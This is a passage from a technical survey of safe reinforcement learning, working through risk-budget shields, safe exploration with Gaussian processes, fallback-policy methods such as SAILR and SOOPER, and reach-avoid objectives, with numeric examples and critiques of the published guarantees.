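This kind of shield therefore does not enforce a violation allowance ε over the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows the same for standard probabilistic shields, which also evaluate each action without accounting for earlier risks.

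They also prove that, for any allowance strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both prevent every unsafe policy and leave every safe policy alone. In their example, a run leads to one of two states, which are equally likely if the allowance is 0.5. Each state has a safe action and a fatal action that always ends in failure. A policy may choose the fatal action in one state, for a total risk of 0.5, but not in both. A shield watching a single run sees only one state, so it cannot tell whether the policy would also have chosen the fatal action in the other.

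Heck and colleagues solve this by starting with a shield that permits only the safest choices. They add another choice only after checking that even the most dangerous policy the larger shield permits stays within the allowance. The resulting shields are safe and can become fairly permissive, but they may need a large record of earlier choices.

### A budget for the remaining risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the remaining risk to the state. Each run starts with a risk budget q equal to the violation allowance ε. At every step, the policy chooses its action probabilities and also assigns a budget q′(s′) to each state that might come next. The choice must satisfy

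Σₐ π(a | s, q) · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) ≤ q

The average of the next budgets therefore cannot exceed the current budget. Each state's budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, and an unsafe state needs a budget of 1.

In the two-action example with ε = 0.2, the first risky attempt uses 0.1 × 1 of the budget. The budget q′ after a safe return must then satisfy 0.1 + 0.9q′ ≤ 0.2, so q′ can be at most 0.111. The table shows a policy that takes the risky action as often as the budget allows.

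| Attempt | Budget before it | Highest permitted probability of the risky action | Risk added to the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.200 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Second | 0.111 | 1 | 0.090 |
| Third | 0.012 | 0.123 | 0.010 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total risk is 0.2, exactly the allowance. The general proof shows that the risk from any state never exceeds its budget.

1. Over zero steps, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state, where the budget is also 1, and 0 in any other state.
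2. Suppose that the risk over the next k steps is never larger than the budget. The risk over k + 1 steps is the average of the risks from the possible next states, so it is at most the average of their budgets.
3. The budget condition keeps that average at or below the current budget. The risk over k + 1 steps is therefore also at most the current budget.
4. This holds for every k, so the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the initial budget ε.

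The proof doesn't use discounting, so a violation at step 1,000 counts as much as one at the start. The budget also handles Heck and colleagues' example, because the policy must divide its risk between the two states before reaching either one. With ε = 0.5, it can assign a budget of 1 to one state and 0 to the other, or 0.5 to each. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall prove that the best policy under their shield is as good as the best safe policy, provided the shield uses the exact minimum risk of each state.

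They trained PPO with this shield on six simulated tasks, including grids with bombs or lava and a Pac-Man game, with allowances from 0.001 to 0.05. Shielded PPO stayed within the allowance throughout training and earned more reward than two other constrained algorithms, though it usually learned somewhat more slowly than plain PPO. It was much slower on the lava grids because it had to find a safe detour, while plain PPO went straight for the goal.

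The method needs the true transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. If the risky action actually failed 15% of the time instead of 10%, the policy in the table would fail in about 29% of runs, above the 20% allowance. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) needs no model because it learns to predict future costs. But its guarantee limits only the expected discounted cost, and weakens as the prediction error grows.

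### Risk budgets with learned probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) combines the risk budget with an interval model. The next budgets must satisfy the condition under the worst probabilities in the intervals. Suppose the data put the failure probability of the risky action between 0.05 and 0.15. With ε = 0.2, the policy may take the action with certainty the first time, with probability 0.39 the second time, and never a third time. If the true failure probability is 0.1, the run's total risk is about 13.5%, below the permitted 20%.

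With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, every policy that stays within the budget also stays within ε in the real environment, so the method provides the full nested guarantee.

The researchers used a simulator to draw between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state-action pair. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit, as in a slippery version of Pac-Man. Shields based on the estimated model alone often earned high rewards but exceeded the permitted risk at small and moderate sample sizes. The shields based on intervals stayed within the limit and earned more as the data increased. However, each evaluation used only 15 runs, and 15 runs without a violation rule out only risks above 18% at 95% confidence, so the main evidence for these shields is the proof.

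The researchers also tested the method without specifying which transitions were possible. Instead, they assumed a known minimum probability for every possible transition. Under this assumption, a large enough sample probably includes all of them.

Sampling every action thousands of times is practical in a simulator, but a fixed dataset may contain only a few examples of the actions that the baseline avoided. The theorems also compare the new policy with the best safe policy, not with the baseline. An operator who has only recorded data would need a separate guarantee that the new policy is no worse than the one it replaces.

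## Enlarging the set of known safe states while learning

Data are scarcest for the actions that a baseline avoids, and a robot can only get more by trying them. Outside a simulator, it has to stay safe from its first move, with hardly any data. Most exploration algorithms don't address this problem. They rely on the assumption that the system can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake, which is false for a helicopter that can crash.

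### Being able to return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. An exploration policy is safe if, when an operator recalls a robot at a random moment, some return policy would bring it home with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted probability of failure. This probability accounts for both chance in the environment and uncertainty about which environment the robot is in. A belief represents that uncertainty by assigning a probability to each possible environment. The guarantee therefore has no separate confidence error δ, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the belief.

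Averaging the possible environments into a single model would not be enough, because it can overstate the robot's chance of returning. Suppose the only way home leads through a door that is permanently locked with probability 0.2, so the robot's true chance of returning is 0.8. In the averaged model, every push opens the door with probability 0.8, so a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get home.

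Enforcing the exact definition of safety is NP-hard. The proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". Each condition can be represented as a row of three stepping stones across a river, one for each part of the condition. To get home, a robot on the far bank must cross one stone in every row, and it can leave a stone only if that part is true. If the belief makes all choices of values equally likely, the robot has some chance of getting home exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution. A fast general method for checking safety would therefore solve every 3SAT problem quickly.

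Moldovan and Abbeel instead enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They use the averaged model but subtract a correction at every step:

c(s, a) = Σₛ′ E[ max( 0, T̄(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a) ) ]

Here T̄ is the average transition probability, and E averages over the belief. For the door, the correction is 0.2 × 0.8 for the outcome "opens" plus 0.8 × 0.2 for "stays shut", or 0.32 per push. The lower bound v on the chance of returning satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32, which gives v = 0.6. This puts the risk of being trapped at 0.4, twice the true figure. Like the penalties in offline learning, the correction accounts for epistemic uncertainty. Unlike them, it lowers the estimated probability of return instead of the reward, so it gives a safety guarantee if the belief is right.

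After every move, the algorithm computes the return policy with the highest bound. It then picks the most informative exploration policy whose average bound is at least 1 − ε. Moldovan and Abbeel tested it on a simulated rover that made 15,000 moves in a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. In the table, information is the reduction in entropy, or overall uncertainty, of the rover's height map.

| Required probability of return | Information gained | Planning time per move |
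|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the averaged model without the correction did just as badly, even with a required probability of 0.98.

### How SafeMDP certifies new states

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm for a robot that knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state s has a safety value g(s), which the robot can measure with some noise, and the state is safe if g(s) is at least a threshold h.

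1. The operator supplies a starting set of safe states, among which the robot can move freely.
2. A Gaussian process estimates the safety value of every state. This is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from nearby measurements and gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is larger further from the data. The algorithm turns each prediction into an interval and keeps only the part that agrees with all earlier intervals. This gives a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s).
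3. The algorithm certifies a state s if some state s′ in the current set satisfies l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h. Here d is the distance between the two states, and L is the smoothness constant, the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance.
4. A certified state joins the set only if the robot can enter it in one move from the current set and can get back through certified states.
5. The algorithm looks for states in the set that might help to enlarge it. These are states where a value as high as u(s) would certify a new state. The robot takes the shortest safe path to the one with the widest interval, measures it, and returns to step 2.

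The algorithm stops when no such state remains or when the intervals of all such states are narrow enough. The return condition in step 4 keeps a rover from driving down to a crater floor that is flat and safe but impossible to leave. It also excludes a goal where the run ends, even if the task is to reach it.

### Six states in a line

Suppose a robot can move left or right along six states, each one unit from the next. A state is safe if its value is at least 0, and L is 1. The robot knows that state 1 is safe and has already measured it. The table gives invented bounds for the other states. The robot doesn't know the true values.

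| State | True value | Bounds before a visit | Bounds after a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | – | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.2 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.8 to 1.0 | – |
| 6 | −0.9 | −1.9 to 0.9 | – |

In the first round, the lower bound of 2.3 at state 1 implies lower bounds of 1.3 at state 2, 0.3 at state 3 and −0.7 at state 4, so the algorithm certifies states 2 and 3 but not state 4. Only state 2 joins the set, because state 3 is two moves away. Another visit to state 1 would be pointless, because even a value of 2.5 there could not certify state 4. State 2 could be worth as much as 3.2, which would certify state 4 by a margin of 1.2. The robot therefore goes to state 2 and narrows the bounds on that state's value to 2.1 and 2.3.

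In the second round, the lower bound of 2.1 at state 2 implies a value of at least 0.1 at state 4, which is just enough to certify state 4. For state 5, it guarantees only −0.9, which is not enough. State 3 now joins the set. Its value could be as high as 2.5, which would be enough to certify state 5, so the robot visits state 3 and finds that its value is between 1.5 and 1.7.

State 4 joins the safe set in the third round, and the robot measures a value between 0.7 and 0.9 there. Even 0.9 is too low to certify state 5, so the algorithm stops with the set {1, 2, 3, 4}. It would also have stopped there if state 5 had been safe with a value of 0.1, because no measurement from the robot's side of state 5 could have proved that state 5 was safe.

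### The theorem and the Mars test

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it also finds every state that it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The safety proof rests on one chain of inequalities for each newly certified state:

h ≤ l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≤ g(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≤ g(s)

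The first inequality is the rule for certifying a state. The second holds if the interval at s′ contains the true value, and the third follows from the definition of L. By induction, the whole set is safe in every round. Because moves are deterministic, the violation allowance ε is 0 and δ is the only probability left. The guarantee covers every move during learning, not just the final policy.

The intervals have to be right for all states and all rounds at once, which makes them very wide. They extend √β standard deviations either side of the prediction, where

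β = 2B + 300 · I · ln³(t/δ)

B limits how irregular the safety function can be, t is the number of the measurement, and I is the most information that t measurements could provide. With δ = 0.05 and I = 1, the first interval extends about 90 standard deviations each way.

In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which puts each lower bound about 1.4 standard deviations below the predicted mean. If the prediction errors are normally distributed, about 8% of these bounds are too high. They intended this setting to provide safety in each round separately, not over the whole run. They also tuned the Gaussian process and used its lower bounds directly to decide which moves were safe, so L affected only the choice of where to explore.

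The simulated rover explored a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars divided into one-metre squares. Slopes above 30 degrees could damage it, so the algorithm used a cautious limit of 25 degrees. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach, without an unsafe move. Without step 5, the rover was safe but explored only a small part of the area. Without the return condition, it quickly got stuck. A rover that ignored slopes and one that moved at random both attempted unsafe moves. The test shows that each part of the algorithm is useful, but the theorem does not cover the settings that made the algorithm work.

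### Exploring for a reward

SafeMDP maps the safe area without regard to reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) add a second phase with their algorithm SNO-MDP. The robot first enlarges the safe set as in SafeMDP, then looks for the policy with the highest reward inside it. They prove that this policy eventually comes close to the best safe one.

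Mapping every safe state first can waste a lot of time, so Wachi and Sui check whether further exploration could be worthwhile. They assign the lowest plausible reward to each certified state and the highest to each uncertified state that might be safe. If the best policy under these rewards stays inside the certified set, the first phase can end. A more practical version also considers how likely each uncertified state is to be safe, but it keeps only the safety guarantee and loses the one about reward.

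In another simulation with Mars data, SafeMDP earned 34% of the reward available to a rover that knew the whole map. SNO-MDP earned 49% on its own, 78% with the early-stopping check, and 81% with the practical version of that check. None of the rovers made an unsafe move, but Wachi and Sui also fixed β at 2 instead of using the value in their theorem.

### Learning from similar actions

The methods of Turchetta and of Wachi and Sui assume that every action has a single known outcome, so they can't handle slippery ice. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, allow unknown transition probabilities. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope close to the ground. The operator tells the algorithm which positions on the two ropes correspond and how much the transition probabilities can differ. If they differ by at most 0.05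 in total, and practice has established the probabilities for a step on the low rope to within a total error of 0.10, then the probabilities for the same step on the high rope are known to within 0.15.

Before permitting an action, the algorithm has to identify all the action's possible outcomes and find a safe way back from each. It relies on a known minimum probability for every possible transition, as does one version of the interval-based shields described earlier.

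With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. It also limits the number of steps on which its policy is noticeably worse than the best safe policy. It saves time by exploring only where the results could help show that a promising route is safe.

In tests on a grid world and a platform game, the safe algorithms never reached a dangerous state. Three ordinary exploration algorithms, which also used the analogies, reached on average between 85 and 5,016 dangerous states in the grid world and between 83 and 768 in the game. But the guarantee permits no risk in the moves themselves, so the algorithm would never let the robot cross the icy grid.

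### Faster computation

The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ of each state. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps running totals for every state. A new measurement changes only a few of these totals, so the update time doesn't grow with the number of earlier measurements.

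The estimate for a state can be wrong by up to Lλ because its neighbours have different values, plus a noise error that shrinks with more data. With the settings used in the 20×20 grid test, the margin is about 0.33 after one nearby measurement and 0.10 after 100, but it can never fall below 0.08. The method therefore needs more measurements than a Gaussian process to enlarge the set.

On a 40×40 grid of Mars terrain, CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP with early stopping. The reward phase took CoLSAFE-MDP 35 seconds and SNO-MDP 76. CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations, while SNO-MDP had one. Murali and colleagues also report that their method certified 1,979 safe states and SNO-MDP 674. The grid has only 1,600 squares, a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 can't be a count of different safe squares.

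### When the smoothness constant is too low

All these methods rely on a correct starting set, and none of them would detect an unsafe state in it. SafeMDP, SNO-MDP and CoLSAFE-MDP also need a valid smoothness constant.

Suppose the operator of the six-state robot believes L is 0.6, but the value drops by 1.0 between states 4 and 5. After the visit to state 2, the algorithm calculates that state 5 is worth at least 2.1 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.3 and certifies it, although its true value is −0.2. The robot moves on through states 3 and 4 as before. In the fourth round, state 5 is the only one that might still help certify state 6, so the robot enters it.

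Every interval in this example contained the true value, and the robot could not have detected the problem from its measurements beforehand. The largest drop it could have noticed was between states 3 and 4, where the bounds show a fall of at least 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6, exactly what the operator's L allows. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem with estimating L from data, which requires measurements that are already safe to take.

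Choosing a very large L is safe but may prevent any exploration. With L = 3, even the upper bound of 2.5 at state 1 is too low to certify state 2, and the robot never moves. The Mars test of CoLSAFE-MDP used L = 0.08, which assumes that flat ground takes at least seven squares to steepen to the 29-degree limit, but a crater rim could easily steepen faster.

### When the intervals are too narrow

A valid L doesn't ensure safety if the intervals are wrong. Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt, which tunes settings and is the basis for SafeMDP. They used an L slightly above the true maximum and intervals of two standard deviations, a common shortcut. The SafeMDP experiment used narrower intervals, of 1.4 standard deviations. SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one test function.

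The proper intervals require B, the limit on how irregular the safety function can be. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers currently cannot derive B from what they typically know about a system. Fiedler and colleagues respond with an algorithm whose safety depends only on L and a limit on measurement noise. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that L is about as hard to estimate as B. It instead computes a deliberately high estimate of B from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe.

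### When moves can go wrong

For a real machine, it is a strong assumption that moves are known and deterministic. A rover that slips towards unsafe ground in even 1% of its moves will probably leave its certified set during a long drive along the edge of that set. The algorithm of Roderick and colleagues would account for the slipping, but only by keeping the rover away from the edge. Moldovan and Abbeel's method could allow a small risk, but it requires a trustworthy belief about the terrain. For drones and other machines with continuous states, many researchers instead let the robot learn while a trusted fallback policy can take over.

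## Falling back on a trusted policy while learning

A robot that sometimes slips can still learn on real equipment if a trusted policy can take over in time. The trusted policy needs to be safe but doesn't need to earn much reward. The learning algorithm tries its own policy and must hand over control before the risk becomes too high.

### Comparing each action with the backup

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, present an algorithm called SAILR that checks every proposed action against a trusted backup policy. A run costs 1 when it leaves the safe set, and it cannot return. Let C(s, a) be the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and then following the backup, and let C(s) be the expected cost of following the backup straight away. SAILR overrides the action if

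C(s, a) − C(s) > η

where η is a small threshold. A simpler rule would limit C(s, a) itself, but it would block every action in a doomed state, where the backup can't help either. SAILR's rule stops intervening there, because all actions are about equally bad.

If the cost estimates are exact, each permitted action adds at most η to the backup's expected cost. The total cost of a run is therefore at most C(s₀) + η/(1 − γ), where s₀ is the initial state. With γ = 0.95 and η = 0.001, the learner adds at most 0.02. So the backup only has to be safe from the start of a run, not from every state.

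During training, SAILR treats each intervention as the end of the run and gives a reward of −1. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then be used to train a policy that avoids interventions, and the operator can later use that policy without the backup. If the policy's value in this modified problem is within e of the best possible, its expected cost is at most e above the limit for training. This is demanding because returns can reach 20 with γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, while an e of 0.05 allows 0.05 of extra expected cost. The policy may also earn less than the best safe policy if that policy would often trigger interventions.

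Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot and on a running half-cheetah that had to keep one of its links within a height range. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than three constraint-based algorithms. One version, which used a simple rule based on the link's predicted height, had no violations in training, but its policy was consistently unsafe once the interventions stopped. The researchers think the rule blocked every action in some states. If so, even the best policy in the modified problem may enter those states after collecting enough reward.

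### Converting expected cost into a probability

SAILR and the two newer methods below all limit expected cost. If each step outside the safe set costs 1 and there is no discounting, an expected cost of at most d means at most a fraction d of runs leave the safe set, as with the limit on unsafe steps described earlier.

With discounting, the limit again covers only the steps up to a chosen time T, and the probability of a violation by then is at most d/γᵀ. For d = 0.01 and γ = 0.95:

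| Last step covered | Lowest cost of a violation by then | Limit on the probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.358 | 2.8% |
| 50 | 0.077 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.0059 | None |

To keep the probability below 5% up to step 100, the operator would have to set d to about 0.0003.

### When SOOPER switches

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) extends the idea to robots with unknown dynamics and continuous states. Its algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model that predicts the next state and gives each prediction a standard deviation σ(s, a), which measures epistemic uncertainty. The admissible set contains every model that stays within β standard deviations of the prediction everywhere, and β is large enough that the set includes the true dynamics with probability at least 1 − δ.

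Finding the worst of these models for the trusted policy would be intractable. SOOPER instead uses the predicted dynamics and adds a penalty to the cost of each step:

Ĉ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ · ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ) ]

Here c is the ordinary cost, ‖σ‖ combines the uncertainties of all the state's components, and the run starts with action a and continues with the trusted policy. Before every action, SOOPER adds the discounted cost so far to γᵗ · Ĉ(s, a). If the total reaches the budget d, the trusted policy takes over for the rest of the run.

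Suppose that d is 5, γ is 0.95, and the robot has accumulated a discounted cost of 2 after 20 steps. An action with an estimated future cost of 6 brings the total to 2 + 0.358 × 6 = 4.15, so the robot can take it. An action with an estimate of 9 brings the total to 5.23 and triggers the switch. If 4 of those 9 units are uncertainty penalty and new data halve the penalty, the estimate falls to 7 and the total to 4.51, so the robot can then take that action. SOOPER thus gradually enlarges the set of policies it can try, without listing safe states.

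### A penalty with a proven size

MOPO subtracts a similar penalty from reward, so a large enough reward can still outweigh it. SOOPER's penalty instead raises the estimated cost, which SOOPER compares with a fixed budget, so no amount of reward can compensate for it.

Wendl and colleagues also prove how large the penalty must be. The estimate is at least as high as the trusted policy's cost in the worst plausible model if

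λ = C_max · ( γ/(1 − γ) ) · (1 + √m) · β/σ_w

C_max is the larger of the maximum single-step cost and a bound on the model's prior variance, m is the number of state components, and σ_w is the standard deviation of the environment's noise. As in MOPO's proof, the factor γ/(1 − γ) appears because a small error in one transition can affect all later costs.

The value of λ used in the proof can be very large. With C_max = 1, γ = 0.99, seven state components, β = 2 and σ_w = 0.1, λ is about 7,200, so an uncertainty of just 0.001 adds about 7 to the cost of a step. In the experiments, σ is the disagreement among several neural networks, and the researchers tuned λ by hand. On a task where a cart had to swing up a pole, raising λ made SOOPER more reliably safe but reduced its reward.

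### A gap in the safety theorem

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is at most d in every episode. The argument starts from the sound observation that whenever an action passes the check, the robot could take it and then switch to the trusted policy, and the expected total cost would still be below d.

However, this check doesn't limit the cost of a policy that keeps taking risks, because it counts the costs already incurred, and a risky action that turns out well adds nothing to them. Suppose the robot can choose between the earlier risky action, which fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns it to the same state, and a safe action that always reaches the target. A failure costs 1, the trusted policy takes the safe action, and the budget d is 0.2. Before every attempt, the cost so far is 0 and the discounted future cost is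 at most 0.1, so SOOPER permits the risky action every time. With γ = 0.95, a policy that always takes it has an expected discounted cost of 0.1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 0.69, more than three times the budget.

The proof does not account for this because it bounds the cost of switching at a fixed step, whereas here the switch happens only after a failure, at a random step. The theorem concerns continuous states with Gaussian noise, but the same problem arises there if the noise carries the robot into a costly region in one attempt out of ten. The risk budgets of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall avoid the problem by shrinking the remaining budget each time the agent takes a risk and avoids the cost, and SAILR does so by limiting the extra risk of every action.

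### Learning to do without the trusted policy

SOOPER trains its policy on simulated runs in the learned model. A simulated run ends where the real robot would switch to the trusted policy, and the final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the trusted policy would earn from there. The learner therefore gains by avoiding the switch only if it can do better than the trusted policy. SAILR instead uses a fixed reward of −1, which does not depend on how well the trusted policy would do.

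The planning objective also includes a bonus for uncertainty. An unfamiliar action has both a higher estimated cost and a higher reward, so the robot seeks out unfamiliar situations as long as the budget allows. SOOPER therefore doesn't need the separate exploration phase that SNO-MDP uses.

Wendl and colleagues use this single objective to bound the cumulative regret, which is the return lost over all N episodes compared with the best policy within the budget. The bound grows in proportion to Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ is the most information that the data could provide about the dynamics. If Γ hardly grows, running 100 times as many episodes makes the bound only about 10 times as large, so the bound on the average regret per episode falls to about a tenth. But doubling Γ makes the bound about 11 times as large. The result assumes that, from every state, the trusted policy incurs no more cost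 than the best policy. Otherwise, SOOPER can approach only the best policy from which a safe handover is always possible.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The trusted policies were first trained in simulators whose dynamics differed from those of the test environment. On five tasks, with five training runs each, SOOPER kept the average cost within the budget throughout learning. Its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the budget. The comparison included SAILR and two standard constraint-based algorithms. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when random disturbances of up to 0.25 affected actions that ranged from −1 to 1.

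One experiment halved the size of the goal that a robot had to find, from 0.3 to 0.15. SOOPER fell back on a policy trained with the larger goal, while SAILR fell back on a hand-written policy that braked. Both methods were safe, but SAILR learned more slowly. Two versions that learned their own policy from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes. Much of the benefit therefore came from starting with a useful policy.

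The researchers then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres to a goal, with 60 control decisions per second. The trusted policy came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended with about twice the trusted policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the budget. These averages don't show how many runs exceeded the budget.

### Checking a policy in many sampled models

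Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check the whole policy before each episode instead of switching during it. Their algorithm draws M possible models of the dynamics and requires

J_c(π, fᵢ) ≤ d − Δ for every i from 1 to M

J_c(π, fᵢ) is the expected undiscounted cost of policy π over a run of fixed length in model fᵢ, and Δ is a safety margin. Since J_c covers the whole run, a policy that keeps taking small risks fails the check if they add up to more than the budget.

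The proof needs at least one sampled model that is close to the truth. The models come from a Gaussian process, and "close" means that no component of the predicted next state is ever off by more than a chosen distance z. The theorem requires

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), where p = exp( −m · (B²/2 + φ(z)) )

B limits how irregular the difference between the true dynamics and the initial model can be. φ(z) measures how rarely a random function from the process stays within z of its mean, and it grows as z shrinks. Each sample is close to the truth with probability at least p, so all M samples miss with probability at most (1 − p)ᴹ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for M gives the formula. With δ = 0.05, B = 1 and an invented value of 2 for φ(z), it gives:

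| State components (m) | Chance that one sample is close (p) | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 35 |
| 2 | 0.67% | 444 |
| 7 | 0.0000025% | 119 million |

The race car has seven state components. Even 119 million is optimistic, because a useful safety margin requires a tiny z. The theorem sets Δ = z · √m · T² · C_max/σ_w, where m is the number of state components and T is the length of the run. Suppose T is 100, σ_w is 0.1, and each step outside the safe set costs 1. To limit violations to 5% of runs, the operator would set d to 0.05 and would need Δ to be smaller than d. z must then be below 0.0000002, which makes φ(z) far larger than 2.

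If M is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy chosen during learning has an expected cost of at most d. If each step outside the safe set has a cost of 1, this is the full nested guarantee, with a violation allowance of ε = d. Vignola and colleagues stress that individual runs can have a cost above d.

Among the policies that pass, the algorithm picks the one with the highest predicted reward, provided that its runs will visit enough uncertain situations. When no safe policy is informative enough, learning stops. The final policy is nearly as good as the best one reachable from the initial safe policies through a continuous series of safe changes.

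In practice, the researchers used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. They say the theorems do not apply to the neural version. The theorems also do not cover the main tests with Gaussian processes, which drew a new random prediction at every step instead of fixing M complete models. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the method stayed within its budget, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it on both. On five harder simulated tasks, the neural version stayed within budget and earned more reward than SOOPER.

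The method also worked on the race car, in three repetitions of 75 episodes. The constraint there limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions to 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. Staying within this limit means that collisions were mild on average, but it doesn't directly limit how often they happened.

### Where a trusted policy could come from

SOOPER's trusted policy must stay within the budget in every model that is plausible before learning starts. The sampling method also needs at least one policy that does this, with some margin. The guarantee is lost if the initial set of models is too narrow to include the true dynamics, but if the set is too wide, there may be no policy that meets the requirement.

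Wendl and colleagues suggest two main sources for a trusted policy. The first is a simulator, in which an engineer can train a cautious policy given a limit on how far the simulator's predictions can be from reality. But measurements can establish that limit only for situations the machine has already been in. The second is recorded data. In one experiment, they trained a policy on two million recorded moves using MOPO with a cost constraint. The policy stayed within the cost budget in their tests, but MOPO's neural uncertainty estimates don't guarantee that it would do so in every plausible model.

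A policy with a long record of safe operation doesn't automatically qualify as a fallback either, because its record covers the situations it normally gets into, while a fallback has to take over wherever the learner has gone. Braking, for example, can't prevent a crash if the car is already too close to a wall. SAILR and SOOPER both try to hand over earlier by estimating the trusted policy's cost from the current state. That estimate is least reliable in states the trusted policy never visits. In those states, SOOPER's uncertainty penalty forces an early switch, whereas SAILR's guarantee weakens in proportion to the estimate's error.

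The quality of the trusted policy matters less if it is cautious enough. In one simulated navigation task, SOOPER reached near-optimal performance within the budget when starting from each of three trusted policies that differed in caution and reward. The sampling method's race-car test began with 25,000 moves recorded using a policy that was already safe, so the algorithm never had to find an initial safe policy.

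## When the goal is to reach a target

A backup policy that brakes can keep a robot in its safe set forever, but it never gets the robot to a destination. For many tasks, the natural measure of success is a policy's reachability probability, which is the probability that a run ever enters a target state. The reach-avoid probability, as before, excludes runs that enter an unsafe state first. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse vehicle that has to get to a loading dock without hitting a worker.

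A safe-set guarantee does not require progress towards the target. On the icy grid, a policy of pushing against the left-hand edge forever meets any violation allowance, but its reach-avoid probability is 0, compared with 0.9 for crossing the ice. The baseline guarantee accounts for arrival if arrival earns a reward, but it compares discounted returns, which also depend on how soon the robot arrives.

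### A faster route that arrives less often

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes. Route A reaches the target at step 2 with probability 0.8, and otherwise leads to a harmless dead end that the robot can never leave. Route B always reaches the target, but only at step 20. Arriving earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns anything. With γ = 0.95, the values are

Route A: 0.8 × 0.95² ≈ 0.72

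Route B: 1 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the baseline takes route B, switching to route A doubles the discounted return, so the switch satisfies the baseline guarantee even with zero slack. It also satisfies a safe-set guarantee with ε = 0, because the dead end is safe. Yet the probability of reaching the target falls from 1 to 0.8. More data would not prevent the switch, since these values are exact.

With a single reward for arriving at step T, the value of any policy is

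Pr(arrival) × E[ γᵀ | arrival ]

The second factor is 0.90 for route A and 0.36 for route B. Discounting understates the importance of both late violations and late successes.

### Raising the discount factor

Route B has the higher value if γ²⁰ exceeds 0.8γ², which requires γ to be above about 0.988. This threshold depends on the routes. It would be 0.9994 if route A succeeded 99% of the time, and 0.9989 if route A still succeeded 80% of the time but route B took 200 steps.

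For any known environment with finitely many states and actions, a γ close enough to 1 gives the right ranking, but no single γ works for all such environments. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* cites a more general result by Alur and colleagues (2022) that, in reinforcement learning, no translation of reachability into discounted rewards preserves optimal policies, or even nearly optimal ones.

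Raising γ also weakens the baseline guarantee. The last column below comes from applying the newer SPIBB theorem to an environment with 25 states, 4 actions, and values between 0 and 1, using δ = 0.05 and an improvement slack of 0.1.

| γ | Value of route A | Value of route B | Observations needed per state-action pair |
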